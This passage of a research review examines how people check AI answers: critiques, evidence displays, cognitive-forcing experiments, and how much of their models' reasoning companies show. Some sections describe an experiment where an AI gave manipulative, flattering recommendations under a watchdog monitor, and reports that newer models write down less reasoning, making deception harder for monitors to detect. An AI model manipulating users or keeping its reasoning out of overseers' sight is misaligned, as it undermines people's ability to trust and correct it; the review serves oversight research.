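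*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports a more favourable comparison, in which people were worse than the AI at answering the test questions but did better when judging answers, and better still when judging critiques of answers. On one set of maths questions, the AI's answers were right 46.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for people critiquing answers and 56.3% for people critiquing critiques. These percentages are consistent with 128 judgments per stage. At that size, the seven-point gap between the AI and people critiquing answers has a p-value of about 0.26, so the result needs a larger test.

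The largest recent study found that AI help can make people worse at correcting the model. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an agent's plan was safe and whether a model was being deceptive. Some people worked alone. Others saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. A third group used a system in which Google's Gemini split the task into subtasks and was meant to leave uncertain ones to the person. The table gives the accuracy of majority votes among three people. The last row is calculated from other figures in the paper.

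| Accuracy | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 65.3% | 63.4% |
| People alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| People with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Where the model was wrong: people alone, then with help | 36.7%, 20.6% | 36.2%, 21.8% |
| Where the model was right: people alone, then with help | 76%, 84% | 78%, 89% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but with help, people agreed with the model more often when it was right and corrected it much less often when it was wrong. The same effect appeared in a safety task. People working alone recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, while those who saw candidate answers recognised 81.2% and those who worked with subtasks recognised 84.9%. Accuracy on safe plans rose with help.

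Someone who always knew whether to believe Sonnet or the unassisted people would have reached 78.0%, so the people had plenty to contribute. But of the rules that Shi and colleagues tested for choosing between them, even the best for each pairing averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources.

Part of the problem was how the aids worked in practice. When the first-ranked candidate was wrong and another was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in one dataset and 16% in another, although the display hid the ranking. On a test of cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks itself, and in 86.5% of sessions it left the person none to fill in. Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational because differences between the groups could have other causes. The aids supplied answers instead of criticising them, so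 the study is better evidence about showing a model's conclusions than about critiques.

*Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of human judges, also concludes that it is hard to help people once they have seen the output of an AI they know is usually right. A critique could instead question the person's own reasoning. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), people estimated house prices, and an AI analysed their arguments for possible flaws. Participants over-relied on the AI less often than with ordinary AI advice, but the work was more mentally demanding.

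### Evidence without the verdict

A checker that searches for evidence could show the reader what it found but not its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues compared several versions of this idea in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Their checker split a sentence from a Gemini response into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. It was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people without help.

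People did better than the checker only on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. On those, the checker scored 60.5% and the majority vote of several people scored 71.3%. The researchers therefore tested nine kinds of help on these uncertain cases, with about 72 people per version.

Accuracy clearly rose only when people saw the quotations and search results alone, from about 69% to 73.3%. The full display of evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence was more persuasive. With it, people judged correctly 84% of the time when the checker was right, compared with 79.3% with evidence alone, but they did significantly worse than with no help when the checker was wrong. These two effects cancelled out.

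One version showed two complete arguments for opposite verdicts. It didn't mislead people when the checker was wrong, but it also didn't help them when the checker was right. Search results without selected quotations had just as little effect, so the benefit seems to have come from selecting relevant passages.

Jain and colleagues then combined the checker's verdicts on cases where it was confident with people's majority judgments on cases where it was uncertain. They report each part separately, so readers can see where the gain came from.

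| Who judged | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| People alone, majority of several | 80.6% |
| Checker alone | 87.7% |
| Checker, with people alone on uncertain cases | 89.3% |
| Checker, with people who saw evidence on uncertain cases | 91.3% |

Of the 3.6 points gained over the checker alone, 1.6 came from asking people about the right cases, and the other 2.0 were gained when people had evidence. Practice may explain some of those 2.0 points, because the people with evidence took part later and many could have done earlier rounds of the experiment.

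A final round makes this more plausible. By then, individuals without help were right on 82.7% of the full set, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer improved their judgments of the uncertain cases (p = 0.65), and the full package with verdict and confidence made those judgments significantly worse (p = 0.004). Help that suits beginners may therefore worsen the judgments of more experienced people, an effect that can't be seen in a single session. The study also concerned single factual sentences, whereas a derivation may have no quotation to show. The nearest equivalent would be to show the premises of a doubtful step without the label "error".

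### Criticality

Chang and colleagues designed Criticality, the prototype compared with ChatGPT in the layout experiments described earlier, to attach evidence to a whole chain of reasoning. They first interviewed five professionals who make decisions from reports, one of whom complained that chat products cite a document without giving the exact table or data point. In Criticality, the user uploads a report and asks a question, and the software builds its reasoning in stages, including the goal, assumptions, points of view, a comparison of options, and consequences. The user can edit each stage before the next one begins.

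Criticality grades the passages it retrieves from the report on a five-level scale, from strong support to strong contradiction. A thin coloured bar shows the balance between support and contradiction, and clicking on a piece of evidence opens the exact passage. Nine icons above each stage rate qualities such as clarity, logic and fairness in red, yellow or green, with suggested corrections that the user can accept with one click.

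In the paper's example, a student uses a long report on future jobs to choose a career. The software has switched off the assumption that he can master technical skills within a certain time because a chart in the report weakly contradicts it. He opens the chart, decides the assumption should reflect his own situation, and switches it back on. The design works as it should here because the objection is specific, the student can quickly inspect its basis, and he has information the software lacks.

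Criticality's default setting is riskier. The software switches off claims that the report contradicts and claims for which the software finds too little support, and only the remaining claims shape the next stage. Like ReasonDiag, it therefore treats missing evidence much like contrary evidence. A user who never opens the passages accepts the software's selection without judging it. In terms of the distinction that Jain and colleagues tested, Criticality shows the evidence and the verdict together, and it applies the verdict unless the user objects.

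The icons have a similar problem, because a user can turn a red icon green with a one-click correction without checking the claim behind it. Four of the five professionals preferred direct recommendations to questions, and none wanted provocations that challenged them. These preferences make sense for getting work done, but recommendations are also the easiest kind of help to accept without thinking.

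The experiment with 13 people changed the structure, evidence and guidance together, so it can't show which change improved their written reasons. A more informative test would use reports and claims with known errors and show everyone the same passages. One group would also see the coloured grades, and another would see the grades with doubtful claims already switched off. If the grades help, people who see them should reject more false claims without rejecting more true ones.

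## Experiments that make users think before they accept

Users can accept an answer without looking at the evidence beside it, even when that evidence is well chosen. Cognitive forcing makes this harder by requiring some thought before the user can accept. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and ruling out an alternative prompt doctors to reconsider their first impression.

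### How forcing could help

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI-assisted decisions in *To Trust or to Think*. They start from dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic judgment from slow deliberation. They argue that people rarely study each explanation and instead follow the AI's suggestions based on a general opinion of how good it is, so a better explanation changes little unless something makes them read it.

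Designers have tried several ways to do that:

- The user answers first and sees the AI's answer afterwards. This keeps the AI's suggestion from colouring the user's first judgment, and a disagreement gives the user a reason to look more closely.
- The interface delays the answer, and the user may form an opinion while waiting.
- The interface reveals the answer only on request, so those who see it have chosen to.
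- The user answers questions about the reasoning, for example about what a step assumes.
- The interface shows part of a solution and leaves the user to complete it.

All these designs make users spend effort up front, whether or not a check is worthwhile. In the earlier example, where checking was worth 36 seconds per answer, a compulsory 30-second wait would use up most of the benefit unless the user spent it thinking about the problem.

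Extra thought helps users tell correct output from incorrect output only if they know something relevant or have something to check. Otherwise, it can only make them more hesitant or more attached to their own opinion.

### The original experiment

Buçinca and colleagues showed pictures of meals to 199 people recruited online. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity for each. It correctly identified the main source of carbohydrate in 75% of the questions. In the rest, it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

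Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, and some of them also saw its confidence when it was low. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table combines these three forcing designs, whose results did not differ significantly.

| Choice of the ingredient to replace | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
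| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Making users think before they accepted a suggestion reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, a significant difference. This offset less than half of the harm done by wrong suggestions, and people without any AI still did much better on the questions where the AI was wrong.

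Forcing did not improve results overall, apparently because its gains when the AI was wrong were mostly offset by losses when the AI was right. Judging from the averages in the paper, when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its explanation at once and about 67% of the time with forcing. Out of 100 questions, forcing would then produce about five more right choices where the AI was wrong and four fewer where it was right. If only 5% of the suggestions were wrong and these rates stayed the same, forcing would produce one more right choice where the AI was wrong and about five fewer where it was right.

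With the same estimates, d′ rises from 0.22 to 0.49, while c falls from 0.47 to 0.19. Forcing may therefore have improved people's judgment as well as making them more cautious. But the estimate depends on a five-point difference that Buçinca and colleagues did not test, so the evidence for better judgment is much weaker than the evidence for lower overreliance.

### Ratings and the need for cognition

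According to the abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The average ratings only partly support this. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated their trust in the AI at 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 without, and their wish to use the system often at 3.62 and 3.78. Neither difference was significant. However, they found the forcing designs significantly more complex.

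Most of the evidence for the trade-off is correlational. People who trusted or liked a system more did worse on questions where the AI was wrong. Trust may have led them to accept mistakes, but people who noticed the mistakes may also have trusted the system less.

The researchers also measured participants' need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys demanding mental work, and split them into two groups at the median score.

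| Result | High need: no forcing, then forcing | Low need: no forcing, then forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong suggestion | 77%, 57% | 50%, 37% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8%, 29% | 9%, 26% |
| Also chose the best replacement for it | 2%, 11% | 3%, 6% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.89, 3.56 | 3.93, 3.93 |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly helped people who like to think (those with a high need for cognition), and that it could widen the gap between them and everyone else. Both groups improved significantly, and by similar amounts, at finding the right ingredient. Only the high-need group improved significantly at the whole task, but that doesn't show that it improved more than the other group. A rough test of the difference between their gains on the whole task, nine and three points, gives a p-value of about 0.13.

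People who enjoy demanding mental work trusted and liked the AI less with forcing, while other people's ratings did not change significantly. Buçinca and colleagues suggest stricter forcing for people less inclined to think hard, since they may benefit from it and seem willing to accept it.

### Warnings, highlights and withheld answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested several kinds of friction with written advice from GPT-4o, whereas the carbohydrate task used a simulated AI with short, uniform explanations. The researchers recruited 400 Americans and analysed the answers of 397. Each person answered two difficult LSAT problems and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, first without advice and then again after seeing it. The researchers supplied a mix of good and bad advice.

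The control group saw ordinary advice with an explanation. Another group saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw red and pink highlights on words the model had given a low probability. For the last group, the advice gave reasons for an answer without stating it. In the jar task, for example, it left out the final multiplication, so people had to do it themselves.

Bo and colleagues counted only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice. So in the LSAT cases they counted, whenever the advice was right, the person's first answer was wrong. The table shows their results for the LSAT task, with d′ and c calculated from the acceptance rates.

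| LSAT advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Without a stated answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | −0.06 |

Highlights are the clearest example of a design that changed acceptance bias. They reduced the use of wrong advice by 18 percentage points and of right advice by 14. Users' ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′) therefore hardly changed, while their bias (c) shifted from favouring acceptance to slightly favouring rejection.

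The reminder seems to have done better, but it is unclear how. It was the same for right and wrong advice, so it could improve discrimination only by making people check more carefully. Yet people who saw it spent about the same relative time on the advice as the control group. The gain in d′ has a p-value of about 0.14 if we treat all the answers as independent, and the jar task showed no such gain.

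Bo and colleagues report that the reminder significantly improved the ratio between the rates at which people followed right and wrong advice (p = 0.04). This ratio can rise when people become more reluctant to follow any advice, even if they are no better at telling right from wrong. For example, people who were as good at this as the control group (d′ = 0.26) but followed only 20% of right advice would follow about 13.5% of wrong advice, giving a ratio of 1.48 compared with the control group's 1.17. The reminder's result was also the only significant improvement in this ratio among 12 comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

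Withholding the answer did more harm in the jar task. Counting advice as followed when people moved their answer more than halfway towards it, the control group followed 80% of good advice and 61% of bad. People who had to finish the calculation followed 45% of each, so they did not distinguish good advice from bad (d′ = 0). They may have skipped the arithmetic or got it wrong. Relative to the time they took on their first attempt, they also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as the control group did.

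People rated the advice less helpful with all three kinds of friction. They also judged their own decisions poorly. Across all groups in the LSAT task, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or ignored the advice than after they chose correctly.

Even the control group in this experiment had to answer before seeing the advice. The experiment therefore tests the effect of adding more friction, and can't show how forcing users to think first affects those who would otherwise accept an answer immediately. Answering first also has a drawback, since the control group kept their own wrong answer in about a third of the cases where the advice was right.

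### Questions about an execution plan

A delay or a reminder leaves users to decide what to think about. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) instead used questions that directed users' attention to particular steps of an execution plan, which is a model's list of what it will do to carry out a request. Users can examine a plan step by step, as they can a reasoning trace, but its steps describe work to do rather than reasons for an answer.

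In an online experiment, 214 people each reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a meeting. GPT-4o had written them beforehand. Three plans contained a deliberate fault, which the drafts repeated. One had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step, and one included irrelevant steps. After reading each plan and draft, people rated how ready the work was. The next screen depended on their group:

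- **Assumptions** (45 people): they chose a step and said what the AI must have assumed about the project to include it. They could pick one of several suggested assumptions or write their own. They had to do this for at least one step.
- **What if** (50 people): they chose the step they considered most critical, then said what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both** (59 people): they answered the assumption question and then the what-if question.
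- **No questions** (60 people): they clicked a button to proceed.

The questions had no right or wrong answers. Afterwards, everyone rated the work again and wrote feedback to the AI. The researchers counted it as overreliance when someone accepted faulty work in this feedback.

Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, a significant difference (p = 0.008). Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no questions. The result suggests that assumption questions are better than what-if questions, but it does not suggest that either is better than asking no questions.

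The effect size reported for that difference corresponds to a gap of at most 19 percentage points. It also implies that the test treated each person's three judgments about faulty plans as independent, which makes the p-value too low.

The paper's more detailed analysis, which allows for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict its main conclusion. It gives an adjusted accuracy of 33% for assumptions, 42% for both questions, 52% for no questions and 58% for what-if questions. This exactly reverses the order in the raw results. People were also less accurate on faulty plans in the raw results but more accurate on them in the adjusted ones.

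The most likely explanation is that the analysis swapped the codes for right and wrong judgments. If so, the assumptions group would have the highest adjusted accuracy, 67%, compared with 48% for the group that got no questions. But the appendix gives two very different p-values for this comparison, 0.002 and 0.33, so only a reanalysis of the data can show whether the questions helped.

Ghosh and colleagues attribute the difference in results between the assumption questions and the what-if questions to the kind of thinking each requires. Identifying assumptions is a form of argument analysis, while imagining a failed step requires people to work out how the failure would affect the rest of the plan. But the suggested assumptions could also explain the difference. GPT-4o wrote them for each step, and some may have pointed people to the fault, whereas the what-if questions came from a fixed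 template.

Total workload did not differ significantly between groups. People found the assumption question less demanding than the pair of questions, but they rated the pair more helpful for giving feedback. The pair did not significantly reduce overreliance.

The effect on trust is less clear. The researchers treated a change in the readiness rating as a sign that people had reconsidered their trust. The assumptions group changed its ratings more often than the group without questions, but the difference was no longer significant after adjustment. The measure also counted changes for the worse as well as for the better, and the paper reports no separate measure of trust after the questions.

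Interviews with another 12 people show how questions can help users check an AI's reasoning. One participant skimmed a draft and did not know where to start checking. When asked about assumptions, this person went back to a step and noticed that the AI had assumed access to information missing from the source material. Others returned to source documents they had barely read. Some found the questions redundant, and one said the what-if question interrupted their thinking.

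### Neutral prompts instead of verdicts

Questions can also accompany the text. KAIST Wonder Lab's *LLM-box vs Thinking-box* (2026) describes Thinking-box, a tool that adds prompts to individual sentences in search answers written by a language model. The prompts are based on a classification of common patterns in false or distorted statements. Each prompt suggests that the reader check something but doesn't say whether the sentence is right.

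In a study, sixteen people each tried the conditions being compared. The prompts made them significantly better at filtering out distorted claims, but they also took longer and reported a higher mental load than with automated verdicts from a language model. The lab's project summary omits the size of these effects and the number of true claims people rejected, so the gain could partly reflect greater suspicion of claims in general.

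These prompts avoid a weakness of automated flags, which can lead people to neglect unmarked text. But because the prompts interrupt reading uniformly, they don't show the reader where to begin. That may be acceptable in a search answer of ten sentences, but if there were a prompt for every sentence and each added five seconds, a trace of 200 sentences would take almost 17 minutes longer to read.

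A question can be more informative if it is based on an assessment of the particular argument. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which an AI presented its assessments as questions. People judged information better with the questions than with explanations or no feedback. The questions could point to a weakness in the argument while leaving the conclusion to the reader.

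### Cases in which forcing did not help

Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that, in a study of 373 participants, three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. The failure was most marked among people with a low need for cognition, which counts against the suggestion that stricter forcing would suit them best.

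One possible reason is that nobody can verify such a prediction at the time of the decision. More thought may help people notice relevant facts, but someone who shares the AI's bias may also find more reasons to agree with it.

Partial solutions have had mixed results. In 2025, de Jong and colleagues tested explanations that left some of the reasoning for the user to work out. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people followed wrong answers less often with a partial solution than with no explanation, and less often still with a complete one. Readers can compare the steps of a complete solution and find contradictions. If the interface hides the faulty step, they have to find the problem without seeing it. A safer design might show all the reasoning and hide only the conclusion, though the jar task shows that this can also fail when the missing calculation is inconvenient.

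Poonsiriwong and colleagues also ran their own test, in which 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation in conversation with an AI. The AI made manipulative recommendations, such as by flattering the user or favouring a brand. Another program monitored the conversation and could warn the user through an animated dog. Some people only saw the warnings as they arose, while others also had to type a reply.

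| Group | Manipulative recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Warning | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a reply | 63.0% |

The warning alone significantly reduced how often people followed the recommendations (p = 0.004). When a reply was required, the reduction was not significant, but the difference between the two kinds of warning was not significant either. Each group had only 30 people, so the study can't show that requiring a reply made the warning less effective. It does suggest that designers should test a simple warning before they add a compulsory task.

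The outcome covers only manipulative recommendations, so it doesn't show whether the warnings also made people reject good advice.

### Forcing with reasoning traces and repeated use

None of these experiments had participants check a full reasoning trace. The table shows what they judged instead and for how long.

| Study | Material | Required thought | Amount of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | Suggested ingredients with explanations | Answer first, wait or request help | 26 questions, about 15 minutes |
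| Bo and colleagues | Written advice | Answer first, and in one group work out the advised answer | 4 questions, about 10 minutes |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Execution plans and drafts | Answer questions about steps | 5 tasks, about an hour |
| KAIST Wonder Lab | Sentences in search answers | Consider neutral prompts | Not given |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Recommendations in conversation | Reply to a warning | 2 conversations |

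Sun and colleagues provide the closest evidence on displayed reasoning. They found no significant effect from delaying the reasoning or showing it on request. Hippo also stops to ask questions, but it asks about the user's preferences and circumstances rather than whether a step is sound.

These designs would work differently with reasoning traces. Someone who can't solve a problem gains little from having to guess the answer first. A question about a particular step might help more, because the reader may be able to judge that step without solving the whole problem. In a long trace, however, software would have to choose the step, and if it chose badly, the reader would check the wrong one. Experimenters would have to compare the question with a plain highlight on the same step to learn how much of any benefit comes from the question rather than from being shown where to look.

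None of these studies followed people over weeks of use, either. Thinking-box is meant to build lasting habits of checking, but the project summary reports no follow-up to support this. Bo and colleagues warn that a fixed disclaimer may lose its effect as people learn to ignore it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues review research on security warnings, which has found that repeated warnings lose their effect and that changing their appearance can slow the decline. Users could similarly learn to click through a question or enter the same reply every time.

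Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. This would save time and might keep users from getting used to the forcing, but it would require a good estimate of when the AI is wrong and when the user could do better. If that estimate came from the model's own confidence, the interface would let users move on quickly whenever the model was confidently wrong.

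## What products display and how people use it

Users of ChatGPT and Claude can accept an answer without looking at the reasoning. The reasoning they can view depends on the company and the product, and the displays have changed several times in 2026.

An appendix to *When the Chain Breaks* lists what seven companies showed of their models' reasoning in March 2026, both in their chat apps and in their APIs, which developers use to build models into their own software. The table updates three entries using later documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic.

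| Company | Chat app | API |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summary (March) | Summary if the developer requests one (June) |
| Google | Summary (March) | Summary (March) |
| Anthropic | Summary (May) | Summary, which developers must request for newer models (November) |
| xAI | Summary (March) | Nothing (March) |
| DeepSeek | Raw trace (March) | Raw trace (March) |
| Qwen | Raw trace (March) | Raw trace (March) |
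| Mistral | Raw trace (March) | Raw trace (March) |

### What OpenAI and Anthropic show

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* (as of June 2026), a "summarizer" writes the text that developers can request. OpenAI doesn't say which model the summarizer uses.

ChatGPT users who chose the Thinking option in June 2026 saw what OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* calls a "Thinking trace", even when the reasoning was short. When ChatGPT switched to Thinking on its own, it sometimes showed no trace if the reasoning was brief. The model could also start by briefly stating its plan, and users could add instructions while it worked. Users can spot a misread request early from such a plan, but not mistakes the model makes later.

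By the end of October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* described a slider for choosing how much the model thinks but did not mention a visible trace, so it is unclear whether the June display still applies. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe two other changes that month. From 7 October, GPT-6 could start answering while it was still thinking or using tools, and add further findings later. Anyone who acts on the first part of such an answer acts before the reasoning is complete. From 16 October, users of GPT-6 Pro could follow several agents working on parts of a task and open the finished parts to see what each agent had done.

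In the Claude app, users see a timer while the model thinks and can expand a section above the answer to read a summary, according to Anthropic's *Using extended thinking* as it stood in May 2026. That document refers to Claude 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the app may look different with newer models.

According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's API documentation, in November 2026 a separate model summarized the reasoning, and no setting returned the raw trace. A trial feature instead shows only the short progress updates that some models write between actions. In Anthropic's example, the model writes that a program never refreshes an expired login token and that the model is about to edit the file responsible. A programmer can open that file to check whether the program refreshes the token.

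Anthropic's API appears on the March list as returning raw reasoning, which conflicts with this documentation. The researchers probably mistook a summary for raw reasoning, because they counted text as raw if it arrived in a dedicated field such as "thinking", and Anthropic delivers its summaries in a field with that name.

The list doesn't identify who or what writes Google's summaries. DeepSeek displays the reasoning model's own text. Both entries date from March and may no longer be accurate.

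### Two examples of summaries

A summary can preserve everything a reader needs to check the answer, or almost nothing. In one of Anthropic's examples, the problem is to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary gives the answer, 21, and the three divisions that lead to it: 1071 is 2 × 462 with 147 left over, 462 is 3 × 147 with 21 left over, and 147 is exactly 7 × 21. Anyone who knows Euclid's method can confirm the answer from these lines.

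OpenAI's example summary is for a question about the capital of France. In more than 70 words, it repeats the answer, describes it as well known and discusses whether to mention the city's charm. None of this would help a reader who doubted that the answer was Paris. That reader would need a source, because the model recalls the fact and has no derivation to show. For the same reason, the example is not a fair test of OpenAI's summarizer.

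The French example also has a heading, "Answering a simple question". Headings let users follow the agent's progress, but they rarely contain a claim that users could check. In *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a forum thread that was active by August 2026, users complained that OpenAI's coding agent Codex showed only headings, although the API offered detailed summaries. One user in the thread described an API response in which 2,588 of the 3,305 output tokens were hidden reasoning.

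### Why companies withhold the raw trace

Anthropic says it shows summaries to prevent misuse. It recommends omitting even the summary when an application won't display it, so the answer starts to appear sooner. The customer still pays for all the reasoning tokens.

OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites safety as the reason for showing only summaries of the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, two earlier reasoning models. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide for people who host the company's open-weight models, warns that raw traces may contain harmful content or information the host did not mean to reveal.

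Willison reported in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one reason for withholding the models' full reasoning when it introduced them in September 2024. He took this to mean that the company did not want others to train models on that reasoning. As a developer, he objected that he could no longer see important details of how a model had handled a complex prompt.

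These reasons have little to do with helping readers check answers, though they may all be sound. *When the Chain Breaks* mentions another reason, which is to avoid giving readers too much information. This is sensible because OpenAI's traces run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. At about three quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, a 20,000-token trace would take about an hour to read.

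Anthropic recommends opening the summary for "learning and verification". It also explains that the displayed reasoning sometimes stops early because its safety systems have detected potentially harmful information. Readers then see a message that some of the reasoning is missing. They get no such warning when a summary leaves out a step.

Several newer Claude models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. Users can still verify the answer if it contains a complete argument, because a valid derivation meets Fok and Weld's standard even if the model wrote it afterwards. But a polished derivation may omit an assumption that the model treated as uncertain or an alternative that it abandoned.

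### What users say they lost

*When the Chain Breaks* argues that summaries remove context that readers need to verify the reasoning. Some users of Google AI Studio, a tool for developers, made the same objection when Google replaced Gemini's detailed traces with summaries. The opening post of the forum thread *Massive Regression* called the change a "fundamental downgrade" and received 107 likes.

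One user in *Massive Regression* used the raw trace to find and correct the model's misreadings of a request. The user also found criticisms of their material in the trace that were missing from the final answer. With summaries instead of the raw trace, the user expected to have to guess whether the model had understood.

In *Massive Regression*, another user described writing a prompt, watching the reasoning, revising the prompt and trying again, and said that a summary makes subtle changes in the reasoning very hard to notice. To support this routine, a summary has to preserve small differences between traces, which is harder than conveying the main idea of one trace.

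People can also lose track of a model's actions. In *Hidden browsing when using reasoning models*, a ChatGPT user reported that only the first web search was still visible. The user wanted to inspect every search term and choice of result, and could no longer tell whether the later searches had taken place. A list of searches lets readers repeat them, though it can't prove that the answer is right.

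These accounts describe how a few committed users used the displays. They don't show that most people check answers better with raw traces, and the experiments comparing traces with summaries found no reliable advantage for traces. A summary could be good enough for an average reader but useless to someone debugging a prompt.

### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Publishing raw traces would help less if models wrote down less of their reasoning. In November 2026, Inc. Russia reported on a study in which OpenAI researchers compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the model behind GPT-6 Pro. They found that newer models were increasingly able to solve hard tasks without detailed intermediate steps. They attributed the change partly to greater ability and partly to the models' architecture, training methods and efforts to reduce computing costs.

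Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch article about one possible cause. According to that article, which relied on reporting by The Information, Astra would use "recurrent depth" to reason outside the usual sequence of written steps. The term generally means that a network processes the same information repeatedly before producing the next token. In the whiteboard analogy, the person could do more work before writing each word. This third-hand account doesn't establish how much of Astra's reasoning goes unwritten.

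The OpenAI researchers wanted to know whether people or programs that monitor models can detect deception and other unwanted behaviour. They did not test whether ordinary readers find it harder to check answers. No layout or summary can recover a step the model never wrote down, and a short trace doesn't mean the problem required little work. A reader who finds a gap can ask for the missing derivation, but the model's reply will be a new explanation, not a record of what it did earlier.

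More readable reasoning can also cost more. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with a long reasoning trace sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computation. A company that serves millions of requests therefore has a financial reason to choose the model that is harder to monitor.

### How often people open the reasoning

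There is little evidence on everyday use. The OpenAI and Anthropic pages described above give no figures for how many users open a summary or how long they read it. The experiments in earlier sections can't supply these figures either, because they mostly took place in arranged sessions.

How often people say they read reasoning traces varies with whom researchers ask. The nine people surveyed for *When the Chain Breaks* were recruited because they knew reasoning models well, and most worked in research or software. Two said they often reviewed traces, six sometimes and one rarely. They reported looking at plans, key assumptions and signs of repetition. Most participants in the Hippo study had rarely or never read traces before. Neither group represents the public, and people may misremember how often they look.

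The missing figures matter because a display can only help people who read it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong. The users in the earlier example, who open one trace in ten and find 60% of the errors there, would catch an average of 3. A much better layout that raised their success rate to 75% would increase the average to 3.75, but so would persuading them to open one trace in eight with the current layout.

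The overall share of traces that people open would still not be enough to judge a display. If users opened the traces of 40% of wrong answers and 8% of right ones, they would still open about one in ten, but they would catch 12 of the 50 errors. Companies would have to link their records of clicks and reading time to later evidence of whether each answer was right.

### Differences between experiments and ordinary use

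Experimenters have good reasons to create conditions that users seldom encounter. Palod and colleagues, for example, needed many wrong answers to detect differences between the displays. They also paid participants for correct judgments because people might otherwise accept or reject answers without engaging with the explanations. Ordinary users may do that, since they usually want to finish a task and nobody asks them to judge each answer.

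Participants in that study saw four wrong answers in a session meant to last about 20 minutes. If a model errs in 5% of its answers, an ordinary user would have to ask about 80 questions to see that many. Participants also couldn't avoid seeing the explanation, whereas a Claude user had to click to open it.

Other differences could make ordinary users better at finding errors. Palod and colleagues chose problems they expected participants couldn't check alone, but ordinary users can run the code, search for a source or ask a colleague. They may also have much more to lose than a 25-cent bonus. An experiment can therefore overestimate how closely people look at a display and underestimate how many errors they would catch by other means.

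Companies could study ordinary use without planting errors in people's work. For coding tasks, they could randomly assign users to different displays, then record whether users opened the reasoning and whether the code they accepted later passed its tests. They would also need to record rejected answers, because a display that made people suspicious of all code would also reduce the number of failures among accepted code.
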